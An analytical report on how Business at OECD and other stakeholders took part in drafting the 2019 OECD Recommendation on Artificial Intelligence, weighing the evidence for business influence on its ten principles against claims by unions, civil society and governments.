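# Business at OECD's role in drafting the 2019 OECD AI Principles

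## Business at OECD and the group that drafted the Principles

Business at OECD is the body through which employers' and industry federations advise the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental organisation in Paris. It is also called BIAC, after its former name, the Business and Industry Advisory Committee. In 2018 and 2019, four of its nominees sat on an expert group of more than 50 people that did the preparatory work for the OECD's Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, which ministers adopted on 22 May 2019. The Recommendation contains the ten OECD AI Principles, five of them values for those who build and use AI and five of them policies for governments. The OECD calls the Recommendation the first intergovernmental standard on AI, and in June 2019 G20 leaders welcomed a set of principles drawn from it.

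Business had seats in the group that drafted the Principles, but that alone does not show that business wrote the text. The claims that business held seats, that it agreed with the final text and that it was responsible for the content each need their own evidence. How much influence a seat gave depends on the OECD's procedure.

### What a Recommendation obliges states to do

Twenty governments signed the OECD's founding treaty in December 1960. The organisation had 36 member states in 2019 and has 38 now. Its aims are economic (growth, employment, trade), and much of its work is analysis and statistics, but it also sets standards. The *Text of the Convention on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development* (1960) allows it to take decisions, which bind its members, and to make recommendations, which the convention does not make binding. The Council, where each member state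 has one vote, adopts both, normally by mutual agreement of all members. A state that abstains does not block the others, but the act then does not apply to it. Any one member government could therefore have stopped the AI text in 2019 by objecting.

OECD Recommendations are not legally binding, but the OECD treats them as political commitments and expects the states that adhere to them to "do their best to implement" them. For the AI Recommendation, the Council also told one of its committees to monitor what governments did and report back after five years. States outside the OECD can adhere too. Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania did so at the start, bringing the total to 42 countries (AIhub, *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence*, 2019).

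Companies cannot adhere to the Recommendation, but in a separate clause the Council "calls on" all AI actors to promote and implement the five values according to their roles. "AI actors" are those who play an active part in the life of an AI system, including those who deploy or operate it. For companies, this is an appeal from governments that has legal force only if a state writes the content into its own law. Some legislators have borrowed from the text. The European Union's AI Act, for example, adopted the OECD's updated definition of an AI system. A business federation therefore had reason to care about the Recommendation's wording, even though it could not bind the federation's members.

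### The standing of Business at OECD

The OECD Council created BIAC by a decision in 1962. The OECD quotes BIAC's "sole objective" as acting as the OECD's interlocutor with the business world. Its members are more than 45 national federations, not individual firms, and according to Business at OECD they settle common positions by consensus. The federations can also nominate company staff as delegates to its policy groups, so a multinational's employee may speak at the OECD on behalf of a body made up of federations. A number of multinationals support Business at OECD more directly, with money and seconded staff, through its "Friends" programme.

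Through its formal status, Business at OECD is consulted every year by the Secretary-General and the Council, and most OECD committees deal with it regularly, according to the OECD's *Civil society* page. These arrangements rest on the Council's decision and on practice. The convention only allows the OECD to maintain relations with outside organisations and to invite them to take part in its activities. Access is also limited, as Business at OECD's *About Us* page offers prospective members entry to "many sessions" of OECD committees, working parties and expert groups, but not to all of them. Business at OECD has no vote in the Council, since the convention gives votes only to member states.

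The Trade Union Advisory Committee (TUAC) has had the same institutional status as Business at OECD since 1962. The OECD also recognises two other advisory bodies in digital policy, CSISAC for civil society and ITAC for the internet technical community.

### From the committee's decision to adoption

The OECD began working on AI in 2016 with a technology forum and held an international conference on AI in 2017. Karine Perset, the OECD official who presented the Principles at the United Nations' Internet Governance Forum in November 2019, traced this work to a 2016 G7 meeting, after which Japan encouraged the OECD to study AI (session transcript, *OF #39 Artificial Intelligence*, 2019). She said the events that followed produced a fairly broad consensus that high-level principles were needed.

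The formal process started in May 2018, when the government delegates on the Committee on Digital Economy Policy (since 2024 the Digital Policy Committee) agreed to form an expert group to scope principles, with the aim of producing a draft Council Recommendation in 2019. At this point, the delegates controlled both the drafting and the decisions. They had also decided to aim for a non-binding document before the expert group met.

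The experts then took over drafting ideas. According to the background note to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), they met four times: in Paris in September and November 2018, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in January 2019, and in Dubai in February 2019. MIT and the United Arab Emirates' AI ministry each hosted a meeting. The Dubai meeting took place at the World Governments Summit, which billed it as the group's last. The group was informal and could debate, draft and propose text but not adopt it. It handed over a final output document. Its published report includes a common understanding of what an AI system is and a framework for the stages of an AI system's life, among other things.

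The digital committee then developed the draft Recommendation, drawing on the experts' document and consulting other OECD bodies. It approved a final version at a special meeting on 14-15 March 2019 and sent it to the Council. At most a little over a month passed between the Dubai meeting and that approval, so a complete rewrite is unlikely, though delegates were free to change any sentence. Business at OECD was also one of the committee's advisory bodies, so the expert group was not its only means of contributing. Ministers, meeting as the Council, took the final decision on 22 May.

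OECD accounts differ on how much of this the experts did. In a report to ministers five years later, the OECD (2024) wrote that the expert group "led" the work. In the abstract of the group's own report, the OECD says the group's work "informed" the draft. Audrey Plonk, who headed the OECD's digital economy policy division, told the November 2019 session that her division, which is part of the organisation's permanent staff, "developed the AI principles". The three descriptions can all be true if experts supplied much of the substance, staff turned it into text and delegates settled the wording. But "led" is stronger than the 2019 background note supports, because according to that note, the experts did the scoping and the committee was responsible for the draft Recommendation. None of the three descriptions credits a particular passage to a particular person or delegation. On the legal position,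 Perset told the same November 2019 session that many kinds of stakeholder took part in the process and that the result was an agreement between governments.

### Who sat in the expert group

The expert group was known as AIGO. Since early 2022, that name has referred to a different body, the OECD's permanent Working Party on AI Governance, whose members are mainly national officials nominated by their governments. In documents from 2022 or later, AIGO normally means the working party, not the 2018 group.

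The OECD's list of participants names 55 members of the original group, with the delegation to which each belonged.

| Delegation | Members |
|---|---|
| National delegations (23 countries) | 31 |
| Invited experts | 13 |
| Business at OECD (BIAC) | 4 |
| Trade unions (TUAC) | 2 |
| Civil society (CSISAC) | 2 |
| European Commission | 2 |
| Internet technical community (ITAC) | 1 |
| Total | 55 |

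National delegations held 56 per cent of the places in the expert group, though not all their members were civil servants (Japan's two were both university professors). The delegations came from 20 of the OECD's 36 member states at the time and from three non-members, Russia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The other 16 member states, including Italy and Spain, had no national delegate in the group. Their first formal chance to negotiate the text came later, in the digital committee, followed by the Council, which is one more reason not to treat the experts' document as final.

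Business at OECD had about 7 per cent of the seats, but it held four of the nine that went to advisory bodies, twice as many as either the trade unions or civil society. The OECD also thanks nine other experts who contributed without being members. These include one more person for TUAC and one more for ITAC but nobody for Business at OECD, which narrows the gap a little. Under later terms, which did not govern the 2018 group, each advisory body may appoint two members to the OECD's present AI expert groups. Any further nominees count as observers, a status that differs little in practice.

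The four were Barry O'Brien, a government and regulatory affairs executive at IBM in Ireland; Carolyn Nguyen, director of technology policy at Microsoft; Ludovic Peran, who worked in public policy and government relations; and Norberto Andrade, a privacy and public policy manager. The OECD's list gives no employer for Peran or Andrade, but Peran is generally associated with Google in this period and Andrade with Facebook. If that is right, all four came from large American technology companies. All four had job titles in policy or government affairs, and none is listed as an official of a national federation. By contrast, one of the two union members was TUAC's own senior policy adviser, and the other came from UNI Global Union, a federation of unions.

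It is not always clear whose view such a nominee gives. At the November 2019 session, the chair introduced Nguyen as someone who would offer a business perspective, and she described her remarks the same way, but she mostly presented Microsoft's own work, such as its internal office for responsible AI and the data it was sharing with the OECD. Under the terms for today's expert groups, participants are asked to use their judgement regardless of the interests of whoever appointed them. A member nominated by business who followed that rule strictly would not be representing business.

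Five of the 13 invited experts also came from companies or AI laboratories, but had no link to Business at OECD: Verity Harding of DeepMind, the AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company; Jack Clark of OpenAI, which a non-profit then controlled; Jason Stanley of Element AI, a Canadian company; Dudu Mimran of Telekom Innovation Laboratories in Israel; and Michel Morvan, who divided his time between a French research institute and the software firm Cosmo Tech. They did not speak for Business at OECD, and their contributions do not count as its work. Together with its four nominees, they bring the number of members with a company or an AI laboratory behind them to nine, or 16 per cent of the group. That figure is a fair measure of industry's presence, but not of the federations' representation. Counting the invited experts also raises civil society's share, since they included Pam Dixon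 of the World Privacy Forum and Nicolas Miailhe of the AI Initiative.

Some members of the group also ran its work, but none of these came from Business at OECD. Wonki Min, a South Korean vice-minister, chaired both the group, which drafted the Principles, and the digital committee, which proposed them. Two subgroups covered "What is AI" and "AI system lifecycle". Javier Juárez Mojica of Mexico's telecommunications regulator and Marko Grobelnik, a Slovenian AI researcher, co-moderated the first. Jim Kurose of the United States National Science Foundation and Nozha Boujemaa of INRIA, the French computer science institute, co-moderated the second.

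The subgroups' subjects reappear in the adopted text, whose opening article defines both an AI system and its lifecycle. Business at OECD steered neither discussion, though its members may well have taken part in both. Michael Witbrock, an IBM researcher, contributed to the subgroups, but the OECD lists him under his employer, not under a delegation. Formal roles are an imperfect guide to who did the work, however. In November 2019 Yoichi Iida, then the incoming chair of the digital committee, introduced Nguyen as "one of the core members" of the expert group. Conference introductions tend to be generous, and Iida did not describe what she had contributed to the text.

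## What business asked for and what the 2019 text says

*Expanding Digital Opportunities*, a Business at OECD statement to OECD ambassadors and the organisation's leadership dated 15 January 2019, is the fullest public record of what business wanted while the expert group was at work. The group held its last meeting in February, so the text could still change.

The statement covers digital policy as a whole, from corporate tax to health data, and mentions AI policy in only two places. In one, Business at OECD calls the OECD's programme to develop AI principles "critical", provided that business and other stakeholders contribute. In the other, it warns that AI and connected devices can "raise challenges for traditional ideas of product safety and liability". Its other requests concern the digital economy in general, so comparing them with the Recommendation means applying general requests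 to a text about AI. If the Recommendation does not cover a subject, governments may have been dealing with it elsewhere.

Business at OECD had also made several of the requests before the expert group existed, and it did not write them with AI principles in mind. In January 2018, four months before the digital committee agreed to form the group, its *Business priorities for OECD action* (2018) called for interoperable policy frameworks, regulatory impact assessments, diverse forms of work and better skills.

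No paper that Business at OECD sent to the expert group or the digital committee in 2018-19 appears to be public. The list of papers on Business at OECD's *Digital Policy Committee* page goes back only to April 2021. The nearest substitute is *Mixed Messages From Recent Meetings on Global ICT Policy*, an account of the digital committee's November 2018 meetings by the United States Council for International Business (USCIB), the American affiliate of Business at OECD. In it, Barbara Wanner, who led USCIB's work on ICT policy and sat in the business delegation, recalled that speakers had stressed a "pro-innovation policy environment" and "risk-based approaches to privacy and security". She was summarizing remarks from both those meetings and the Internet Governance Forum, held the same week, and did not report what anyone had said about the AI principles in particular.

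### The ten Principles in outline

The Recommendation opens with a preamble that gives the Council's reasons but makes no recommendations. Definitions come next, followed by the values and the policies in two numbered sets.

The five values are inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being (1.1); human-centred values and fairness (1.2); transparency and explainability (1.3); robustness, security and safety (1.4); and accountability (1.5). The Council addresses 1.1 to all stakeholders, meaning everyone involved in or affected by AI systems, and the other four mainly to AI actors.

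Under the five policies, governments should invest in research and development (2.1), foster a "digital ecosystem" of infrastructure and ways to share data and knowledge (2.2), create a policy environment that helps bring trustworthy AI into use (2.3), prepare people and labour markets for AI (2.4) and co-operate internationally (2.5).

In the table, "met" means the text contains the substance of what Business at OECD requested, and "partly met" means it leaves out something important. "Not met" means the text deals with the subject but doesn't give business what it wanted, and "not addressed" means it doesn't deal with the subject. A verdict of "met" shows only that the text agrees with the request.

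| Request in January 2019 | Relevant part of the Recommendation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AI principles developed with business and others | The Recommendation as a whole | Met |
| No regulation of technologies before market maturity | 2.3: review of rules, controlled testing | Not met |
| Balance of consumer protection and innovation in safety and liability | 1.4: no "unreasonable safety risk"; nothing on liability | Partly met |
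| Regulatory impact assessment and later evaluation | 2.3 and 2.5: review of rules, metrics | Partly met |
| Interoperable rules across countries | 2.5: global technical standards | Partly met |
| Effective and predictable intellectual property | Preamble only | Partly met |
| Free flow of data across borders | 2.1 and 2.2: data sharing, without mention of borders | Not addressed |
| Skills and lifelong learning | 2.4: skills, training through working life | Met |
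| Diverse forms of work on an equal footing | None | Not addressed |
| Social dialogue that respects national context | 2.4: "including through social dialogue" | Partly met |
| Support for research and for small firms | 2.1 and the opening of the policy section | Met |

### Regulation, safety and liability

In its most consequential request for a future AI law, Business at OECD asked the OECD to "advise against regulating technologies that have not yet reached market-maturity". The Recommendation contains no such advice. Under 2.3, governments should "review and adapt, as appropriate, their policy and regulatory frameworks" to encourage innovation and competition for trustworthy AI. A government could do this by removing obstacles to AI or by passing a new law on it. In the preamble, the Council also accepts that some existing frameworks may be unsuitable and that governments may have to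 develop new approaches. The values apply throughout an AI system's lifecycle, which begins with planning and design, long before a product is mature.

Other wording in the OECD text does favour business here. It says governments should consider "experimentation to provide a controlled environment" in which developers can test AI systems and scale them up, often called a regulatory sandbox. The preamble refers to the need for a "stable policy environment" that "preserves economic incentives to innovate". These passages serve some of the same purpose as the January request, and a more generous reader might say the request was partly met, but none of them gives a government a reason to wait.

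On consumer policy, Business at OECD wanted a balance between a high standard of protection and "not stifling innovation or access to markets for new technologies". The safety standard in 1.4 partly meets this request. It allows some risk, since AI systems should function appropriately and "not pose unreasonable safety risk", but it covers foreseeable misuse and "other adverse conditions" as well as normal use. On liability, the other half of the request, the Recommendation does not settle who should pay when an AI system injures someone, or whether the injured person must prove fault. The accountability principle in 1.5 is broader and leaves those questions to national law.

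Business at OECD also urged the systematic use of regulatory impact assessments, in which officials estimate a rule's costs and benefits before adopting it, and evaluation of rules afterwards. It cited the OECD's own finding that member countries had no systematic way of checking whether laws achieved their aims. The closest wording in the Recommendation is in 2.3, which lists "assessment mechanisms as they apply to AI systems" among the frameworks governments should review. That could mean assessing rules, but it fits assessing AI systems at least as well. Under 2.5, governments should gather evidence on progress in implementing the Principles, which is a form of evaluation but does not cover the cost of national laws. The clearest duty to assess anything falls on companies, since under 1.4 AI actors should manage risks at every phase of the lifecycle "on a continuous basis".

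That duty also fits the "risk-based" approach that Wanner reported from November 2018. The risks named in 1.4 are privacy, digital security, safety and bias, and she mentioned the first two. Of everything business is known to have said in those months, "risk-based" comes closest to the operative wording of a values-based principle. But the phrase is very general, and risk management was already familiar at the OECD, which had a Recommendation on digital security risk.

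### Standards, intellectual property and data

Companies that sell in many countries benefit from compatible rules, and Business at OECD asked for "interoperable policy frameworks". Its own research with the International Federation of Accountants put the cost of regulatory divergence at more than USD 780 billion a year in financial services alone. The OECD text uses "interoperable" to describe AI rather than policy. In 2.5, it calls on governments to promote "multi-stakeholder, consensus-driven global technical standards for interoperable and trustworthy AI". A technical standard can help two systems work together or give engineers a common way to test them, but a company may meet it and still face conflicting laws in two countries. The Recommendation partly meets the request by giving the governments that adhere to it a common set of aims.

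The adopted wording is closer to what business said later. *Top 10 business priorities* (2019), Business at OECD's May statement to ministers, listed "interoperability and harmonization of technical standards" among the subjects on which the organisation would work with the OECD. The digital committee had already approved the draft by then, so the drafters could not have been acting on this statement.

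Intellectual property appears only in the preamble. In January, Business at OECD called intellectual property protection "a crucial incentive for innovation" and wanted all OECD committees to reinforce the role of an "effective and predictable" system. The Council lists intellectual property rights among the existing frameworks that "already have relevance to AI", alongside human rights, consumer protection and competition, and adds that some of these frameworks may need reassessment. The reference to economic incentives also helps business. None of the ten Principles includes a call to protect intellectual property, and some favour openness instead. Under them, governments should encourage investment in open datasets and foster the sharing of "AI knowledge", which the Recommendation defines to include code, algorithms and models. The words "as appropriate" leave room to exempt trade secrets.

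Business at OECD had long been concerned about the movement of data across borders. In April 2018 it convened a roundtable on data localisation, meaning rules that require companies to keep or process data within a country, and in January it described cross-border flows as "central to global value chains". The Recommendation covers access to data but not its movement between countries. Under 2.2, governments should consider mechanisms "such as data trusts", which manage data on behalf of others, to support sharing that is "safe, fair, legal and ethical". The text mentions data crossing borders only in the preamble, where it cites the OECD's older guidelines on privacy and "Transborder Flows of Personal Data". In May, Business at OECD's requests on trade still included a call for the OECD to develop standards on cross-border data flows.

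### Work, skills and investment

The 2019 text matches what business asked for most clearly on skills policy. Business at OECD reported that 78 per cent of the national federations in its 2018 survey had put human capital among their top five reform priorities. It called for closer work between business and government on training, more science and mathematics teaching, and lifelong learning as the norm. Under 2.4, governments should work with stakeholders, equip people with "the necessary skills" and support workers through "training programmes along the working life". The Recommendation includes the main request but does not cover curricula or how to finance lifelong learning, which business had called a priority. The trade unions also wanted training policies for lifelong learning.

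The two sides differed more over employment. Business at OECD wanted governments to stop treating some jobs as "non-standard", to put diverse forms of work on an equal footing and to give workers on every type of contract access to social protection. It also opposed a universal basic income. None of this is in the Recommendation. Under 2.4, governments should support people "affected by displacement" and promote the quality of jobs, entrepreneurship and productivity, but the text contains no preference for one kind of contract over another.

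Business at OECD conditionally supported "meaningful" social dialogue, which is negotiation and consultation between employers and workers' representatives, often with governments taking part. It wrote that such dialogue was "not an end in itself", that no universal blueprint existed, and that other models of employee relations could also help companies adapt. The Council called on governments to make the shift to AI fair for workers, "including through social dialogue". The word "including" leaves governments free to use other means, which suits business. The text does not include the conditions about local traditions and alternative models.

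Fifty-seven per cent of the federations had named more effective research policy as a top reform priority, and Business at OECD asked for better incentives for research and more public-private collaboration. Under 2.1, governments should consider long-term public investment and encourage private investment, including in work on the social, legal and ethical questions that AI raises. Business had also sought targeted support for small and medium-sized enterprises, and the policy section opens with a call for "special attention" to them. Business at OECD described the OECD as the best place to agree on how to measure the digital economy, and 2.5 calls for "internationally comparable metrics" on AI research, development and deployment.

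On 11 March 2019, three days before the digital committee met to approve the draft, Business at OECD's Secretary-General, Russell Mills, told an OECD summit that talk of challenges should be balanced with the opportunities of technologies such as AI, for example in health (Digital Watch's *Going digital, stakeholder session* (2019)). The preamble has that balance, as the Council first recognises AI's potential to improve welfare and productivity, and then its possible effects on jobs, inequality, democracy and privacy.

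### What the values demand of companies

Most of the five values concern how companies should build and use AI, but the January statement contains few requests on that subject. Business at OECD neither asked for the duties described here nor opposed them in that document, so labelling them "met" or "not met" would be misleading.

Under Principle 1.2, companies should respect human rights, democratic values and the rule of law, including "internationally recognised labour rights". That term normally covers the freedom to join a union and to bargain collectively. The duty to respect these rights and values has no exception for context or technical difficulty. Principle 1.2 also differs in emphasis from the January statement, in which Business at OECD presented labour relations as a product of local culture and law.

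Under Principle 1.3, companies should make people aware when they are interacting with an AI system, "including in the workplace". An employer that used such a system to rank job applicants or allocate shifts should therefore disclose it. Business at OECD had praised "maximizing transparency about change" as part of good employee relations, but it was writing about new business models in general, not about telling workers that an AI system was involved in a decision.

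Under the most demanding part of 1.3, companies should give people harmed by an AI system information that enables them "to challenge its outcome". This information should be "plain and easy-to-understand" and cover the factors and logic behind a prediction, recommendation or decision. If a bank used a model to refuse a loan, for example, the applicant would need to know which factors the model considered and how they led to the refusal. But the Recommendation does not specify who should hear the challenge or what should happen if it succeeds.

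Traceability, under 1.4, makes such answers possible. AI actors should be able to trace datasets, processes and decisions through the lifecycle, so that they can analyse a system's outcomes and respond to inquiries. This means keeping records, and a company that bought its model may have to obtain some of them from the supplier. Under 1.5, AI actors are accountable both for the "proper functioning" of their systems and for respecting the other values.

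Most of these duties come with qualifications that limit what is expected of firms. The safeguards in 1.2, the information in 1.3 and the traceability in 1.4 should be "appropriate to the context" and "consistent with the state of art". Risk management depends on the actors' "roles, the context, and their ability to act", and accountability depends on their roles, the context and the state of the art. A hospital that uses a diagnostic tool need not do everything that its developer must do, and a developer need not give an explanation that no existing technique can produce. A company could, however, be expected to explain more as methods improve. The Recommendation does not name anyone to decide what a given context requires, so companies largely judge that for themselves until a legislator or regulator decides.

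The values are in large part closer to the unions' published requests than to those of business. TUAC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, an account of the expert group's first meeting in September 2018, lists union priorities: a "right of explanation", human command over AI systems, audits for bias and security risks, and money to help workers keep or change their jobs. The Recommendation has softer versions of several of these. It contains no right of explanation, but companies should give people information they can use to challenge an outcome. It includes "capacity for human determination" as an example of a safeguard, without requiring it for every system. Companies should manage the risk of bias but need not commission an audit. TUAC also wanted collective bargaining and obligatory validation when developers test AI, and the Recommendation mentions neither by name.

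The American business group USCIB (2019) welcomed the principles on the day they were adopted and stressed that they were "not prescriptive". Its president, Peter Robinson, praised them for calling on AI actors to commit to transparency and demonstrate accountability. Both descriptions fit the text, since the values set out what companies should achieve and leave most of the method to them. Much of that freedom comes from the qualifying phrases, none of which Business at OECD had asked for in its January statement.

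## How much of the text can be credited to business

Business at OECD influenced the Recommendation if some of the text would have been different without pressure from business. VentureBeat's *How Microsoft, OpenAI, and OECD are putting AI ethics principles into practice* reports a similar claim about Japan. According to a case study it cites by Jessica Cussins Newman of the University of California, Berkeley, the G20 would not have adopted AI principles without Japan's leadership. A match between the text and what business requested is much weaker evidence of influence. For example, the passage on training matches a business request, but the trade unions wanted it too, so it might well have been included even if business had said nothing.

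Evidence of business's influence on the text has to be indirect, because nobody can rerun the negotiations without the four business nominees. The first test is whether business made its request before delegates settled the wording, which they did by 15 March 2019. The second is whether a party with more power over the text wanted the same thing anyway. The third is whether the draft changed in the direction business wanted after the request.

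The timing of a request can rule out influence on the text but cannot prove it. The rival test can understate business's influence, because a company may persuade its own government, which has a vote, to make the same request. Business had access to governments. In Business at OECD's *Tackling COVID-19, Addressing Business Priorities for Global Governance* (2020), a review of its year, the acting head of the US mission to the OECD wrote that his country "greatly values input from business". The revision test is the most informative, but it requires successive drafts, and none appears to be public. Influence can also mean keeping something out, which may leave no trace in the final text.

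### Who has claimed credit

The strongest claims for business come from USCIB, the American affiliate of Business at OECD. On the day of adoption in May, USCIB (2019) wrote that a "core group" of its members, working through Business at OECD, had "contributed directly" to the values and the policies. USCIB's president said they had "played a direct role in shaping" the Principles. In July, USCIB added that experts from Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft had "actively shaped" the Recommendation. Those four companies match the four business nominees, which supports the usual association of Peran with Google and Andrade with Facebook. But USCIB did not identify any sentence they had proposed, and its May statement also credited input from governments, unions, civil society and the technical community.

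Business at OECD itself claimed less. In its 2020 review, it wrote that Barry O'Brien, the IBM executive, "regularly led our engagement" in the expert group, which it said had drafted the Principles. O'Brien was also a vice-chair of Business at OECD's digital economy committee, so at least one of the four held an office in the organisation that nominated him.

Elsewhere in the review, Business at OECD claimed more broadly that the outcomes of the May 2019 ministerial meeting and the instruments adopted there "reflected critical policy recommendations" from its statement to ministers. That statement came too late to have shaped the AI text. Its examples were stakeholder involvement, data governance and the OECD's evidence on tax, competition and trade, and did not include the AI Principles.

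Other participants also claimed credit. CSISAC's *AI Artificial Intelligence OECD Announces AI Principles* (2019) credits civil society groups with a "key role" in developing the Principles, along with Public Voice, a project of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American privacy group. At the Internet Governance Forum in November 2019, Katarzyna Gorgol of the European Union's delegation to the United Nations said the European Commission had worked so closely with the OECD that its priorities were "well reflected" in the text. Makiko Yamada, a Japanese vice-minister, showed the same session eight draft principles that Japan had presented to G7 ministers in 2016, including transparency, safety, privacy and accountability. She said they were "not bad for the first trial" compared with the OECD's final text.

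These claims can all be partly true, but none links a particular passage to the party claiming credit. Much of the content had also appeared in earlier AI principles. *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2018) collected 27 sets, including those from Google, Microsoft, IBM and the Japanese government. Morley, Floridi and colleagues (2019), in *From What to How*, described the OECD text as the latest of more than 70 such documents in three years and wrote that its values and recommendations "are not new". A match between the OECD text and a group's position on transparency or accountability is therefore very weak evidence that the group influenced the text. BSA (2019), a trade association for software companies, called its own AI principles "closely aligned" with the OECD's but did not claim any part in writing them.

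Companies had, however, helped create these shared ideas. In academic slides on the origins of the Principles, McNeil treats the drafting committee and earlier policy forums as places where participants build policy frameworks through debate. If the Principles came about this way, a company could have shaped them by publishing its own principles in 2017 or 2018, even if the OECD never changed a draft at its request. The three tests would not detect such influence, which would belong to the individual companies and not to Business at OECD.

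### What happened to the experts' draft

The expert group's published report, *Scoping the OECD AI principles*, is the obvious document to compare with the adopted text. Its abstract suggests that governments kept the experts' work on AI systems and their lifecycle, at least in outline. The Recommendation defines an AI system as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans, and describes a lifecycle that runs from design through testing and deployment to operation and monitoring.

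The duties on companies are harder to trace. The abstract does not show whether delegates kept, softened or strengthened the experts' proposals. It mentions the adoption on 22 May, so the OECD published the report afterwards, and the published version may differ from the document delegates received in February.

Harvard's Berkman Klein Center had two people in the expert group. Its *What are the OECD Principles on AI?* and the OECD's *Overview and agenda* (2020) both present the experts' proposals as the starting point for the Principles, but neither identifies any change that delegates made.

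The World Privacy Forum, like business, had access to the later stage. In *OECD draft Council Recommendation of AI is now final*, Dixon (2019) thanked the OECD for inviting the Forum to the digital committee's meetings as well as to the expert group. She reported that the committee adopted the text on 15 March.

### The non-binding form

Delegates chose a Recommendation, which is voluntary, before the expert group first met. That suited business, but its nominees to the group cannot take credit for the choice. Business at OECD could have argued for a voluntary text earlier in the digital committee, but none of its known papers from that period shows that it did.

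The unions and civil society do not appear to have asked the OECD for a binding decision instead. TUAC wanted "operational, legal and ethical standards" for AI. Marc Rotenberg, EPIC's president and one of CSISAC's two members in the expert group, wanted the United States and other democracies to "establish red lines for certain AI applications". Both demands point towards law, but national governments could meet them whatever form the OECD text took. Rotenberg also praised the US administration for backing the OECD process, and *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019) lists the Trump administration among those that endorsed the principles.

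USCIB's phrase "not prescriptive" can also refer to a text's level of detail, which is separate from its legal force. A voluntary code, for example, can be very exact. The legal form of the AI text was fixed early, but its level of detail was still open to negotiation when the business nominees joined.

### Duties that depend on context

Business has its best claim to credit for the phrases that tie a company's duties to its role, the context and the state of the art. These phrases suit suppliers such as Microsoft and IBM, whose customers often decide how to use a system. Carolyn Nguyen, the Microsoft nominee, told the November 2019 session that a "really unique" part of the process was the recognition that everyone active in a system's lifecycle has a role, "not just a tech provider". She did not say who had proposed this idea.

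Unions and civil society had stated their demands with fewer qualifications. TUAC wanted a right of explanation and audits. According to Valeria Milanes, a member of CSISAC's steering committee, civil society's input included the Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence, which *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) dates to 2018. The Guidelines' twelve principles are written as rights, obligations and prohibitions. The 2019 Recommendation does not include their obligation to shut down a system that humans can no longer control or their ban on secret profiling.

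One phrase in the Universal Guidelines does seem to have influenced the OECD Principles. The guidelines include a "right to human determination", and under Principle 1.2 companies should adopt safeguards "such as capacity for human determination". The wording is distinctive, it appeared early enough to be used, and civil society had submitted the guidelines. This is stronger textual evidence than any known for business, although unions made a similar demand for human command over AI. But the Principles reduced the right to an example of a context-dependent safeguard. The public documents do not identify who, if anyone, asked for that weakening.

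Governments had their own reasons to want flexible wording. According to the OECD's background note, the Recommendation was meant to be "flexible enough to stand the test of time" in a fast-moving field. General wording also makes it easier for 36 governments with different laws to agree. Robert Strayer, a US deputy assistant secretary, told the November session that he wanted regulation to allow companies "to continue to innovate". He spoke six months after adoption, so his remarks are only a rough guide to the American position during the talks.

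Other powerful parties therefore shared business's position on this point. Business had not requested the qualifying phrases in January 2019, though its nominees could have done so inside the expert group without leaving a public record. It is plausible but unproven that business influenced the wording here. Comparing drafts from before and after a business comment could settle the matter.

The phrases have practical consequences. The captions of the November session are garbled, but near the end a participant from a youth summit seems to have asked whether people should avoid using AI systems that no existing technique can explain in plain words. The captions stop before anyone answers, and the Recommendation has no rule on this.

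### Labour rights

The reference to "internationally recognised labour rights" in Principle 1.2 has more obvious sponsors than business. In September 2018 TUAC complained that collective bargaining and "just transition funds" were missing from some debates about AI. EPIC's *OECD to Announce International Standard for AI* (2019) quoted the passage on labour rights the day before adoption. Some governments were also interested in the subject. The OECD's list of participants shows that Germany's member came from its labour ministry, and the preamble cites a 2016 statement by OECD labour ministers.

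The unions' claims need the same tests as those of business. TUAC raised labour issues in time to affect the draft, but governments might have included labour rights without its input. Its call for "same rights for all forms of work", in a statement to ministers dated 20 May (TUAC 2019), came too late to affect the draft.

Business had not asked for the labour clause and would have had little reason to add it, which suggests that business did not control the text. But it may not have opposed the clause either. The OECD's Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, which the preamble also cites, already covered employment and industrial relations, so companies gave up little by accepting the phrase. On the day of adoption, USCIB's president welcomed the "important safeguards" in the Principles.

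Business may have gained more from the omission of collective bargaining, which TUAC wanted in the Recommendation. The text refers instead to social dialogue, a broader term. Business at OECD has since stressed, at a Berlin event in November 2019 and a conference in February 2020, that social dialogue takes many forms beyond collective bargaining. The omission fits that position, but it also suits any government that does not want to promote collective bargaining. No public draft shows whether collective bargaining was ever in the text.

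### Voluntary principles and law

A broader criticism is that companies help write voluntary principles so that governments will feel less need to pass laws. Morley and colleagues, who discussed the OECD text among others, support part of this criticism. They wrote that the many sets of AI principles partly reflect different parties' desire to shape the debate "around their own priorities", and that such principles have no legal grounding, so a country or company can switch to a more convenient set. They warned of "ethics shopping", or choosing principles to justify what one already does, and "ethics bluewashing", or making misleading claims about one's ethical conduct.

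But they did not accuse companies of weakening the OECD text, and they thought the growing agreement on principles might reduce the risk of ethics shopping. Christy Hoffman, general secretary of UNI Global Union, shared the critics' worry but welcomed the Principles. When they were adopted, she said AI should not be "self-regulated and left to the big tech companies" and praised the Principles as a "much needed regulatory framework for national governments".

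The main reply to the criticism is that governments decided by consensus, which was not automatic. According to TUAC (2019), the same ministerial meeting ended without a comprehensive statement for the third time in a row, because ministers could not agree on the substance. They did adopt the AI text, which officials had prepared in advance. Its adoption shows that every government could accept the text, but not that ministers examined each phrase. Consensus can also produce soft wording without pressure from companies, since any government can hold out against a stricter duty, so the soft wording is weak evidence of such pressure.

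Unions and civil society welcomed the text, with reservations. TUAC's *OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence calls for a “fair transition”* approved of the commitment to social dialogue but listed subjects that needed more attention, including workers' data, liability for harm to workers and the algorithms that affect pay on online platforms. Christina Colclough of UNI, who sat in the expert group, called the adoption "ground-breaking", and Dixon called the final version "strong". CSISAC's statement was also favourable but included Rotenberg's call for red lines. These organisations had helped to prepare the text, so they had some reason to praise it. Still, their open welcome makes it hard to dismiss the text as a business document.

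The unions did not support everything the OECD did afterwards. TUAC's *Risk-agnostic approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers* criticised later OECD guidance for not mentioning the risks that AI poses to workers.

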